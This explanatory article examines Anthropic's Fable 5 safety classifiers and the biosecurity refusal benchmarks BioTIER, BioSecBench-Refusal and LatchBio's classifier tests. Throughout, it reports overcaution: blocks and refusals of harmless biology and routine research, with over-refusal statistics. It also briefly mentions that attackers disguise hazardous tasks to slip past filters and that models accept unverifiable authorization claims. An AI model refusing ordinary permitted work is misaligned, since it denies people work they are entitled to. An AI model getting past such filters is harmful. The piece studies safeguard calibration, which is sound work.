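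Anthropic therefore had Fable 5 fall back "for the time being" for most requests about biology and chemistry. In August, Anthropic wrote more bluntly that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". The June announcement disclosed the block, but far below the 5% figure. News readers could easily have missed how broad the block was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) mentioned only "certain" requests in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation.

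The 5% figure counts each session once, however many fallbacks it contains. It covers all the classifiers and includes sessions in which they fired correctly. If nearly every session with a biology question triggered a fallback, those sessions made up at most about 5% of the total.

Users noticed within a day. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported on 10 June that Fable 5 was refusing customers' harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that, on the same day, asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to Opus 4.8, though the question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

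### Where the classifier draws its line

Anthropic places biology requests on a spectrum from clearly benign to clearly harmful. Dual-use work is next to the harmful end, and a safety margin separates it from the clearly benign requests. The classifier's constitution defines which content is in scope. At launch, the boundary was so far towards the benign end that the margin included questions that were almost certainly harmless.

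Anthropic set the classifier to catch nearly everything in biology and expected "a high number of false positives", so it may have understood the school question about natural selection that it blocked in June. Even a classifier that understood biology perfectly would have blocked that question if its rules and training were designed to block biology. The 2025 classifiers blocked graduate chemistry questions for a different reason, which the team identified as their weak grasp of chemistry.

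When the classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus answers in the same conversation, which then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation. According to Anthropic's help page, the classifier also checks files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything about biology. For customers who use the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, a blocked request ends without an answer unless they have set up a fallback.

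### A test with 120 exam questions

An outsider's unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* measured the block in the first days after the release. It used MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam on which Anthropic had tested its 2025 classifiers. The tester sent the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects, one at a time, to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8, which served as a control. Each question went through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. A script counted a block whenever Claude Code returned an error about Anthropic's usage policy.

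| Subject | Why the tester included it | Fable 5 blocked | Opus 4.8 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | No plausible danger | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | No plausible danger | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | No plausible danger | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | Ordinary teaching close to a sensitive field | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | Ordinary teaching close to a sensitive field | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
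| College medicine | Ordinary teaching close to a sensitive field | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | A field the classifiers target | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | A field the classifiers target | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All subjects | | 43 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long muscles take to restore phosphocreatine after very hard exercise. A third was a thermodynamics question, with no particular connection to living things, about how many phases can be in equilibrium in a three-component mixture. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions through the same program, so Fable 5's safeguards caused the blocks, not the test software.

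The report's overall false-positive rate of 36% depends on the mix of questions, which the tester divided equally among eight subjects. A test with more philosophy and less biology would have produced a lower rate from the same classifier. The rates for single subjects are more informative, but each rests on only 15 questions. All 15 high-school biology questions were blocked, which would still happen about once in 40 tries if the true rate were about 78%. None of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics were blocked, which by the same standard is consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%.

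The report also emphasises that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology, but the difference could be chance. Only four of the 30 questions in those two subjects got through, all of them in virology, which would happen about one time in 20 if the classifier treated both subjects alike. It is safer to conclude only that the classifier blocked most questions in both subjects and made no visible allowance for the easier one.

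One person ran the test, at one time and with one program, on the first questions in each file rather than a random sample. The report warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model, and the results for "What is protein?" suggest that its behaviour did change or vary that week. But Anthropic later admitted that it had blocked almost all biology queries, which agrees with the result. The test also found wide but incomplete blocking in neighbouring subjects, and it gives a rough idea of how far the safeguards had spread in a year and a half. On MMLU chemistry questions, the 2025 classifiers, which guarded against chemical weapons only, had a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The nine blocks out of 15 in this test are compatible with a rate as low as 32%, which is still about twenty times higher.

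The tester's script received an error and no answer from Opus. For a student, this is an inconvenience, and the message that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy" is odd. When an agent divides work among several helpers, one such error can stop the whole job, according to the report. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) also mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task.

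### What the benchmarks measured

Companies and researchers compare models by their scores on standard tests. Fable 5's fallbacks made these scores hard to interpret because testers had to decide whether an answer from Opus 4.8 counted as Fable 5's. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects several testers' reports. The share of each test that Fable 5 did not answer itself varied widely with the mix of questions.

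| Material | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions, by Anthropic's count | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a combination of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions run by Vals AI | Nearly 100% of questions |

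Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, published two versions of its Fable 5 results. In the first, Opus 4.8 retried whatever Fable 5 refused, and its answers counted toward the score. In the second, every refusal counted as a failure. Between the two versions, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% (second place) to 55.56% (94th place). Its score on the overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

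The two GPQA scores also give a range for the share of questions the safeguards stopped. The scores can differ only on questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so those questions make up 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62% of the test. Any other refused questions must be among the 6.82% that the combined system got wrong. The safeguards therefore stopped between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. GPQA covers physics and chemistry as well as biology, so blocking only biology questions would probably not have stopped that many.

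The relevant score depends on how someone used Fable 5. People using Anthropic's chat app got roughly the system that scored 93%, in which Opus answered the questions Fable 5 didn't. The app showed users when this happened, but the score doesn't separate out Opus's answers. A chemist who called the model through the API without setting up a fallback got something closer to the system that scored 56%. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 itself could answer the questions.

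Agents' Last Exam shows that a fallback can also reduce accuracy. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, but the pass rate was 17.6% where the safeguards diverted some or all of the work to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch may not explain the whole gap. Fable 5's combined rate of 22.0% put it behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 24.0%. The figures also appear inconsistent unless the testers calculated the rates on different sets of tasks, because a combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, not 35%.

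Claude Code made the problem worse by recording a switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers who did not search the logs could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that removing the classifiers for the test would not solve this either, because the score would then be for a model that the public can't use. Anthropic's own tables now mix models in the same way. For the benchmarks in *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company left its safeguards on, let Opus models finish most of the blocked tasks and scored the rest as zero. It noted that this probably lowered the Fable models' results.

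### The August retraining

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 later in June, after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. The model was back in service by 1 July, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That episode concerned cybersecurity, and the broad block on biology stayed in place until 6 August.

Over several weeks, Anthropic's staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses of biology in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. They then generated training examples from the new rules, retrained the classifier on them, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research. Raising the threshold alone would have let through more of everything near the boundary, including the requests Anthropic most wants to stop. Retraining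 can move harmless requests away from the boundary without moving the others.

In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Since the new classifier still catches most dual-use and harmful requests, nearly all the fallbacks that disappeared must have been for requests that Anthropic is content to let Fable 5 answer. By the company's own standard, at least about 85% of the June classifier's biology fallbacks were needless, so its precision was at most about 15%. This calculation takes the August wording literally, but in September Anthropic restated the result more narrowly, as an 85% drop for "benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". If the figure covers only those requests, it doesn't show what proportion of all biology fallbacks remains.

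How much a user benefits also depends on what share of their fallbacks the biology classifier caused. If it caused 80% of them and the other classifiers kept firing at the same rate, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would remove 68% of the user's total. For a programmer whose share was 10%, the same cut would remove 8.5%.

Patients who ask Fable 5 to explain lab results or symptoms, and students who use it to learn biology, now face far fewer interruptions. Anthropic also promised healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks, but made no similar promise to people who work in virology, toxicology or molecular design, whose requests still go to an Opus model. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

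A virologist's block rate could therefore have stayed the same even though biology fallbacks as a whole fell by 85%. Suppose the June classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks, 900 on everyday questions and 100 on professional ones. If the new classifier lets through 850 of the everyday questions and none of the professional ones, fallbacks drop by 85%, and the professionals' share of them rises from 10% to 67%.

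### Releasing early with a wide block

Anthropic defends the June launch by comparing it with a delay. A precise classifier takes time to build because it must separate harmless requests from dual-use ones and withstand people who try to trick it. Waiting for one would have kept Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months. Launching with the wide block let people use the model for programming or law at once, and biologists still had Opus, as they would have had during a delay. Anthropic weighed the block's drawbacks against the possibility of a catastrophe. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities the person could not find elsewhere. It also cited the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which judges that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

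The comparison is persuasive for a biologist who knew about the block and kept using Opus. It is weaker for someone who started a long task on Fable 5 and lost it halfway through, because a delay would not have left that person worse off.

Critics mostly complained about blocks on harmless questions. Understanding AI called the filters "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model", but accepted that a company with a model this good at hacking has reason to be cautious. According to the *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, block rates like those it found made the model largely unusable for tutoring, coursework help and discussing scientific papers. But these users lost little when the fallback worked, because Opus 4.8 answered every question in that test and is strong enough for basic questions, such as a student's question about giraffes.

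Critics can find stronger evidence in Anthropic's launch announcement. Anthropic reported that its protein designers completed parts of drug design about ten times faster with Mythos 5. Its scientists also compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model had written them, and preferred those from Mythos to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. When Fable 5 falls back on a molecular biologist's request, an Opus-class model answers it. The people with the most to gain from the stronger model therefore could not use it for their work, and the August update mainly removed blocks where the fallback had disadvantaged users least.

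Anthropic can answer that this is unavoidable. Any help that Fable 5 can give a vaccine designer and Opus can't could also help someone designing a weapon, so the loss to researchers and the protection against attackers come from the same gap in ability. The classifier's only input is text, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If that is right, retraining the classifier will never be enough to serve professional virologists safely, and Anthropic has to find out who is asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program does this by vetting professionals and giving those it approves more permissive safeguards.

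The disagreement is then about how much danger the gap adds. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company was not certain of the second judgement and kept the same biology safeguards. The block on advanced research therefore seems to be based partly on what the tests may have missed, and a critic who trusts the tests more than Anthropic does could reasonably want it narrower.

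### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1 came out in September with the retrained classifier, and questions about life sciences research and development still went to Opus. The current version followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a public model with strong biology safeguards, and invites biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos instead. The fallback for biology is now Opus 5, a newer model than the one used at launch. A block is therefore less of a setback than it was in June, though Fable has also improved since then.

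On its help page, Anthropic still advises against using the Fable models for professional biology, but it also ranks biology among its categories with the lowest false-positive rates. Both are possible because intended blocks don't count as errors. Suppose a virologist sends 100 legitimate requests, of which 80 are dual-use and 20 are about something else, such as the wording of a grant application. The classifier blocks all 80 dual-use requests and one of the other 20. Anthropic would report a false-positive rate of 5%, because it counts only errors among those 20, while the virologist would consider all 81 blocks errors.

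The August update widened the gap between the two standards. It removed many of the blocks that Anthropic counted as errors and kept the ones Anthropic intended, so the official rate fell sharply while the virologist's 81% may not have changed. Anthropic's help page gives only the ranking of its categories, not the rate, and a low-ranked category could still have a substantial rate.

Whether a customer pays for a block also depends on the ranking. Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers for biology, distillation and frontier AI development stop before the model has written anything. It doesn't charge for such blocks in other categories, where it considers mistakes more common. If a classifier in any category interrupts an answer, the customer pays for the input and for whatever the model had written by then. Anthropic charges extra for an answer from Opus, at Opus prices, but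 credits part of the cost of sending the conversation to a second model.

Anthropic says it charges for early blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Someone looking for a jailbreak may need to send thousands of variations, and a fee on each failed attempt makes the search more expensive. But on Anthropic's definition, a low false-positive rate means that most blocked requests are about subjects Anthropic wants to block, not that most come from attackers. Legitimate virologists and drug designers routinely ask about those subjects. At Fable 5.2's standard price of $8 per million input tokens, a blocked request that includes 100,000 tokens of papers and lab data would cost a researcher 80 cents, plus the cost of having Opus answer it.

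## Tests that score legitimate and dangerous biology separately

A company's own false-positive rate doesn't count the blocks it intended, so outsiders who want to know how safeguards treat biologists have to write their own test questions. The 120-question test of Fable 5 on seconds0.pages.dev contained only harmless questions, so it could measure how often the safeguard blocked them but not whether it stopped dangerous requests. In 2026, several groups wrote one set of biology requests that a model should refuse and another that it should answer, and scored each set separately. A model could easily get a perfect score on either set alone by refusing everything or answering everything.

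### BioTIER's three sets of prompts

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built BioTIER, a benchmark of 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand and took each one through three rounds of expert review (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026).

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer, according to SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
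| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except vetted researchers who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The first set covers the narrow topics that would help most with a biological attack. The second covers methods that virologists use routinely and attackers could misuse. In one published example, a scientist wants help defending a vaccine project that a biosafety committee has flagged. SecureBio classes the third set as harmless, but 60 of its 144 prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, such as one about how to tell vaccine antibodies from those produced by infection. The other 84 are ordinary biology questions, such as why an experiment recovered no DNA.

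The refuse score is the share of the first two sets (398 prompts) that a model refuses. The permit score is the share of the third set that it answers, so one minus the permit score is a subgroup false-positive rate. SecureBio sent each prompt ten times. A response counted as a refusal if the provider's filter stopped it, or if a jury of three small language models classified it as lacking the substance the user had asked for. An answer with warnings counted as an answer.

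Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and June 2026. Refuse scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, but most models had permit scores above 98%.

| Model | Refuse score | Permit score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning (xAI) | 77.3% | About 98% or more |
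| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 73.4% | About 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | About 98% or more |

No model scored above 90% on both. Opus 4.8 came closest, and the Grok models gave up some refusals in exchange for answering nearly everything harmless. To rank such models, one has to decide how to weigh the two errors. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, use Youden's J, which in BioTIER's terms is

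J = refuse score + permit score − 1

A model that refuses the same share of dangerous and harmless prompts has a J of 0, however strict it is, and a perfect model has a J of 1. Opus 4.8 scores 0.81 to 0.84 and Grok 4.20 about 0.77. Sonnet 4.6 has the highest refuse score but a J of only 0.73. J gives equal weight to refusing harmless prompts and answering dangerous ones. A company that fears a catastrophe would reasonably treat answering a dangerous prompt as the worse error, so it could prefer Sonnet 4.6.

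RefusalBench consists of 47 groups of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each group set the same task for different targets: a human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and either a regulated toxin or a protein from a regulated organism. Grok 4.20 had the highest J of 19 models, at 0.787, though six others refused more often. Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at catching the dual-use prompts, so its extra refusals were of the safer ones.

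### The refusals of Claude Sonnet 4.6

The two scores still average over many topics, but Marshall and colleagues published enough detail to break them down for Sonnet 4.6. The table counts a prompt as refused if the model refused it in at least seven of ten attempts.

| Prompts | Number | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | 238 | 96% |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | 146 | 98% |
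| Harmless, close to the boundary | 60 | 23 | 38% |
| Harmless, ordinary biology | 84 | 10 | 12% |

Sonnet 4.6 handled 495 of the 542 prompts (91%) as SecureBio wanted. The score is high mainly because the dangerous prompts outnumber the harmless ones, and a model that refused every prompt would score 73%. An average over ordinary traffic would also hide the refusals of harmless biology prompts. If 1% of a chat service's harmless requests were about biology, and a tenth of those were close to the boundary, refusals of the biology requests would add only about 0.15 percentage points to the refusal rate for all harmless requests.

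The result is much worse for a verified researcher, who SecureBio thinks should get answers to both the harmless and the dual-use prompts, 293 in all. Sonnet 4.6 refused 179 of them, or 61%. It refused dual-use prompts about as often as catastrophic ones, so its refusals don't reflect the distinction SecureBio draws between the two sets. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows the same pattern in a less strict model, which refused 63% of the catastrophic prompts and 67% of the dual-use ones while answering 97% of the harmless set. Under the test's rules, refusing both sets is correct for the public, but a company that wants to open dual-use research to verified scientists will need a safeguard that can tell them apart.

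SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes over-refusal to judgement calls at the edge of risk and calls it a minority problem. The first claim is mostly right for Sonnet 4.6, since 23 of its 33 needless refusals were close to that edge. But the model also refused three of the six prompts on protein engineering, which SecureBio classes as ordinary biology.

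A newer model fits that explanation less well. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that on 29 October, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless prompts and refused about 99% of the risky ones. It therefore refused about 90 of the 144 harmless prompts. Even if those included all 60 boundary prompts, it must also have refused about 30 of the 84 prompts on ordinary biology. Its pooled score would still be 83%, higher than GPT-5's 80%, even though GPT-5 answered almost every harmless prompt.

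A week later, Opus 5.5's permit score had risen to 56.7% and its refuse score had barely moved. SecureBio traced the change to blocks by the provider's filter, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it has kept reducing its classifiers' false positives. The improvement supports SecureBio's view that reducing one type of error need not increase the other by the same amount. Earlier in the year, the refuse score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5% with almost no loss of harmless answers. Over roughly the same weeks, GPT-5.5's refuse score fell by 15 points. Benchmark scores therefore need dates, because they can change while the model's name stays the same.

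Among the more recent models, Grok 4.7 comes closest to doing well on both kinds of prompts. In early November it refused about 80% of risky prompts and answered 97% to 99% of harmless ones, though its refusal score had been 88.5% a month earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of safe prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

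### Research tasks for agents

BioTIER consists of single questions, whereas biologists increasingly give an AI agent a dataset and a task. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 107 such tasks. The 61 "Routine" tasks come from analyses in published research. One asks for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional requests that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, which an agent can usually recognise only by analysing the attached data.

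The benchmark comes from the companies LatchBio and American Wetware. LatchBio sells data-analysis software to biologists. Its biosecurity arm sells benchmarks, audits and identity checks to AI companies, as Latch Biosecurity's *Scaling AI in Biology Responsibly* advertises. LatchBio therefore has a commercial interest in showing that current safeguards are poor, because biologists lose time when models refuse their work and AI companies might pay for help improving the safeguards.

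The team tested 16 configurations, which paired ten models with different harnesses, the programs that let a model read files and run code. Each configuration attempted every task three times. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. The Claude Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both. About one run in ten produced nothing usable, and the team counted those runs as not blocked, so the real refusal rates may be slightly higher.

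The two refusal rates rose and fell together across configurations, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the safeguards mostly react to wording. Most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model had started the task. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks, while the model declined only 4%.

The test's design makes it likely that current models will appear to obstruct scientists more than attackers. The routine tasks often contain words such as "pathogen", while the experts who wrote the red-team tasks avoided obvious warning signs, so any filter that relies on vocabulary will do badly. The comparison shows that careful attackers can get past these filters, but it gives little information about clumsy ones. The refusal rates on routine work don't depend on the comparison and are more useful to a biologist.

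Wintermute and colleagues also asked agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and the Grok models recognised 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden threats, compared with 13% before. But in one configuration GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of routine tasks, in addition to the 40% that its filter blocked. Asking a model to look for danger seems to have improved its detection only slightly while making it more suspicious of all users.

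xAI's Grok 4.6 later did better. LatchBio reports that it was the only model to refuse more than half of the red-team tasks and answer more than half of the routine ones, whichever harness it used. Nearly all its refusals came from the model's own reasoning. It would answer a request to neutralise a toxin, for example, and refuse one to redesign it. More than half on both sides is a modest standard, since a model could meet it and still miss almost half the threats. The result does suggest that a system can separate the two kinds of work better if it examines the biology.

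### Open-source classifiers on the same tasks

Providers' filters are hard to study from outside because a block doesn't reveal which component caused it. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six classifiers that anyone can download on 33 red-team and 40 routine tasks from the benchmark. LatchBio pasted the data files into the text, ran each task three times and took the majority verdict.

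| Classifier | Red-team tasks missed | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 8 of 33 (24%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Qwen3Guard | At least 17 of 33 (52%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| WildGuard | About 22 of 33 (67%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 25 of 33 (76%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Nemotron | 30 of 33 (91%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Shieldstral, most accurate threshold | 33 of 33 (100%) | 0 of 40 |
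| Shieldstral, strictest threshold | 25 of 33 (76%) | More than half |

The number of tasks that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard missed can be estimated from LatchBio's overall rankings. LatchBio ranks WildGuard level with Shieldstral's best result of 40 correct verdicts, and 29 of WildGuard's correct verdicts must be legitimate tasks it allowed. Qwen3Guard must have fewer correct verdicts than Llama Guard 4, which leads with 43. Both estimates of missed tasks are rough because LatchBio's overall scores are not all consistent. For example, LatchBio gives Nemotron an accuracy of about 28%, but Nemotron's two error rates imply 52%.

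A classifier that flagged tasks at random would have error rates that add up to 100%. Llama Guard 4's add up to 79%, which is only just distinguishable from chance with 73 tasks, and those of gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron add up to slightly more than 100%. Mistral's Shieldstral classifier had an AUC of 0.41, which means that it gave legitimate tasks higher danger scores than red-team tasks more often than not, and changing the threshold would not correct that ranking.

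Five of the six classifiers blocked a study of how a meningitis virus binds, and four blocked an Ebola diagnostic test. Disease names seem to trigger blocks here, as identity words did in the comment filters. Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and three times to red-team tasks. It usually labelled the threats it caught as misuse of a code interpreter, so even its correct verdicts may have little to do with biology.

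The test puts these classifiers at a disadvantage because most were trained to recognise many kinds of harmful text, and none could run the analysis that would expose a hidden hazard. Only Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard accepted a written policy on biosecurity. LatchBio acknowledges that the tasks are unlike the material some of the classifiers were trained on. Its results don't apply to the private classifiers at Anthropic or OpenAI, which were built for this purpose.

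### Who decides what is legitimate

SecureBio classes its permit prompts as harmless because its experts agreed that they are, but a company could disagree. Six of the prompts concern the ethics and policy of secrecy in biological weapons programmes, and Sonnet 4.6 refused five of them. Anthropic might regard those refusals as a safety margin, or even as intended, while a historian of arms control would call them mistakes. SecureBio received some of its funding from AI companies, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders did not help design the test.

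Wintermute and colleagues say that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", and that an ideal agent might refuse some of them. They measure how strict a safeguard is and leave developers to decide how strict it should be. They correctly argue that refusing work adapted from the literature is stricter than the standard of scientific journals, but a journal publishes a finished result, whereas an agent may carry out the next step for someone who couldn't do it alone. The 74% at the top of their range is therefore a rate of refused research, which may include both classifier mistakes and dual-use blocks that the provider intended.

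### From test prompts to real work

BioTIER has only six prompts on each harmless topic. Sonnet 4.6 refused five of the six on how pathogens evolve, which is compatible with a true refusal rate from 36% to over 99%. Sending each prompt ten times shows how consistently the model responds to it but doesn't increase the number of different prompts. The rates for broader groups are more reliable. The refusal rate was 38% near the boundary (plausible range roughly 26% to 52%) and 12% on ordinary biology (roughly 6% to 21%), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

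The mix of prompts also differs from any real person's. Boundary questions make up 42% of the permit set. If one in ten of a biologist's harmless questions were boundary questions, Sonnet 4.6 would refuse about 15% of the harmless questions at its measured rates. If eight in ten were, it would refuse about 33%. LatchBio found much wider differences between fields when it ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its full set of biology benchmarks in September. The model answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one therapeutics benchmark, but never refused tasks on model organisms, such as one about zebrafish chromatin.

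Real users also supply context that the tests leave out. BioTIER's prompts come without earlier conversation, and BioSecBench-Refusal provides data files but no credentials. Weidener and colleagues reworded the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. On a sample of 36 prompts, the refusal rates of three models from other companies changed by 27 to 87 percentage points, while those of two Claude models changed by less than 7. A single benchmark score may therefore be a poor guide to how some models behave inside a particular laboratory's software. It may predict Claude's behaviour better, but that stability could also mean that explaining the purpose of a request seldom helps Claude users.

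Claude's refusal rate also varies with the software used to run it. On the same tasks from one LatchBio benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Scoring each response as an answer or a refusal also loses information. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models often hedged on dual-use prompts and then partly helped. BioTIER counts such a response as an answer if it contains the requested content, however incomplete or inaccurate. A permit score near 100% therefore shows that a model will discuss harmless biology, but not that a scientist could rely on what it writes.

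bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a real request on which both the refusal and the quality of the answers could be judged. Josh Quick, a molecular biologist, wanted a literature review on a method for removing human DNA from patient samples before sequencing. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all produced reports, and Quick graded two of the open-weight ones at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. It was one question and one judge. For this researcher, though, the block cost little more than the time it took to switch models. An attacker could switch just as easily, since DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts that BioTIER's designers wanted refused.

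## Security researchers and the cyber classifiers of Claude and ChatGPT

A biology classifier can at least look for the difference between neutralising a toxin and strengthening it. In computer security, a request often doesn't show whether the work is legitimate or criminal. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weak points. Testers and criminal intruders probe the same kinds of server for the same flaws, and both need exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw to make a system do something its owner never allowed. Only the tester has the owner's permission, and nothing in the request proves it.

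If testers and intruders send the same requests in the same proportions, any classifier that reads only text will flag the same share of both. Its detection rate, d, then equals its false-positive rate, f. The ratio d/f measures how much evidence a flag provides, and when it is 1, a flag does not change the odds of harm. Neither a different threshold nor better training would change this, because the text contains no difference to learn.

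A tester can mention the contract, but an intruder can make the same claim. Anthropic treats a model's tendency to accept such claims as a weakness. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it reports that the underlying model "accepts unverifiable claims of authorization" somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

### Anthropic's four categories

In July, after Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic published the four categories of request that it trains the model's cyber classifiers to tell apart.

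| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware or spyware, hiding from antivirus software, moving stolen data out of a network, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until it can restrict access to people it trusts |
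| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, reading logs, incident response, malware reverse engineering, training courses | Block nothing |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly practise some of the activities it prohibits, such as evading defences and moving data out of a network. It prohibits them because they help attackers far more than defenders and are common in real attacks. For the high-risk category, the company agrees that content can't be used to determine whether the work is legitimate, and asks instead "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

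The next table applies the categories to a security professional's everyday tasks. A red team imitates a real attacker from start to finish.

| Task | Category | What a block would be |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst reads server logs after an alert | Benign | A false positive |
| An analyst takes malware apart to see what it does | Benign | A false positive |
| A developer fixes a flaw that somebody has already reported | Benign | A false positive |
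| A consultant lists which of a client's servers are reachable from the internet | Low-risk dual-use | Safety margin |
| A tester breaks into a client's network under contract | High-risk dual-use | Intended |
| A researcher writes an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious | High-risk dual-use | Intended |
| A red team checks whether its test malware gets past a client's antivirus software | Prohibited | Intended |

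An analyst and a penetration tester at the same security company could therefore be blocked equally often, but nearly all of the analyst's blocks would be errors by Anthropic's own standard, while nearly all of the tester's would be correct detections. A more accurate classifier would help the analyst but do little for the tester, who needs Anthropic to change the rule or make an exception.

Anthropic expects most blocks on benign work to come from the safety margin. Users can't tell these blocks from ones where the classifier misread the request, because both produce the same notice.

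### Where the categories blur

The July list of benign uses includes malware reverse engineering. But Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page updated in October, warns everyone outside the company's programme for vetted security professionals that its classifiers may interrupt "malware analysis or exploit validation". Both statements can be true, because the list describes what the classifiers are meant to do and the help page describes what users should expect. The classifiers may still interrupt a malware analyst outside the programme who is doing work that Anthropic permits.

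An analyst who wants to know what a piece of malware does has to show the model the code. So does a criminal who wants help debugging it, which is on the prohibited list. The two requests may differ only in the question attached to the code, and the classifier also has to account for users who disguise their purpose.

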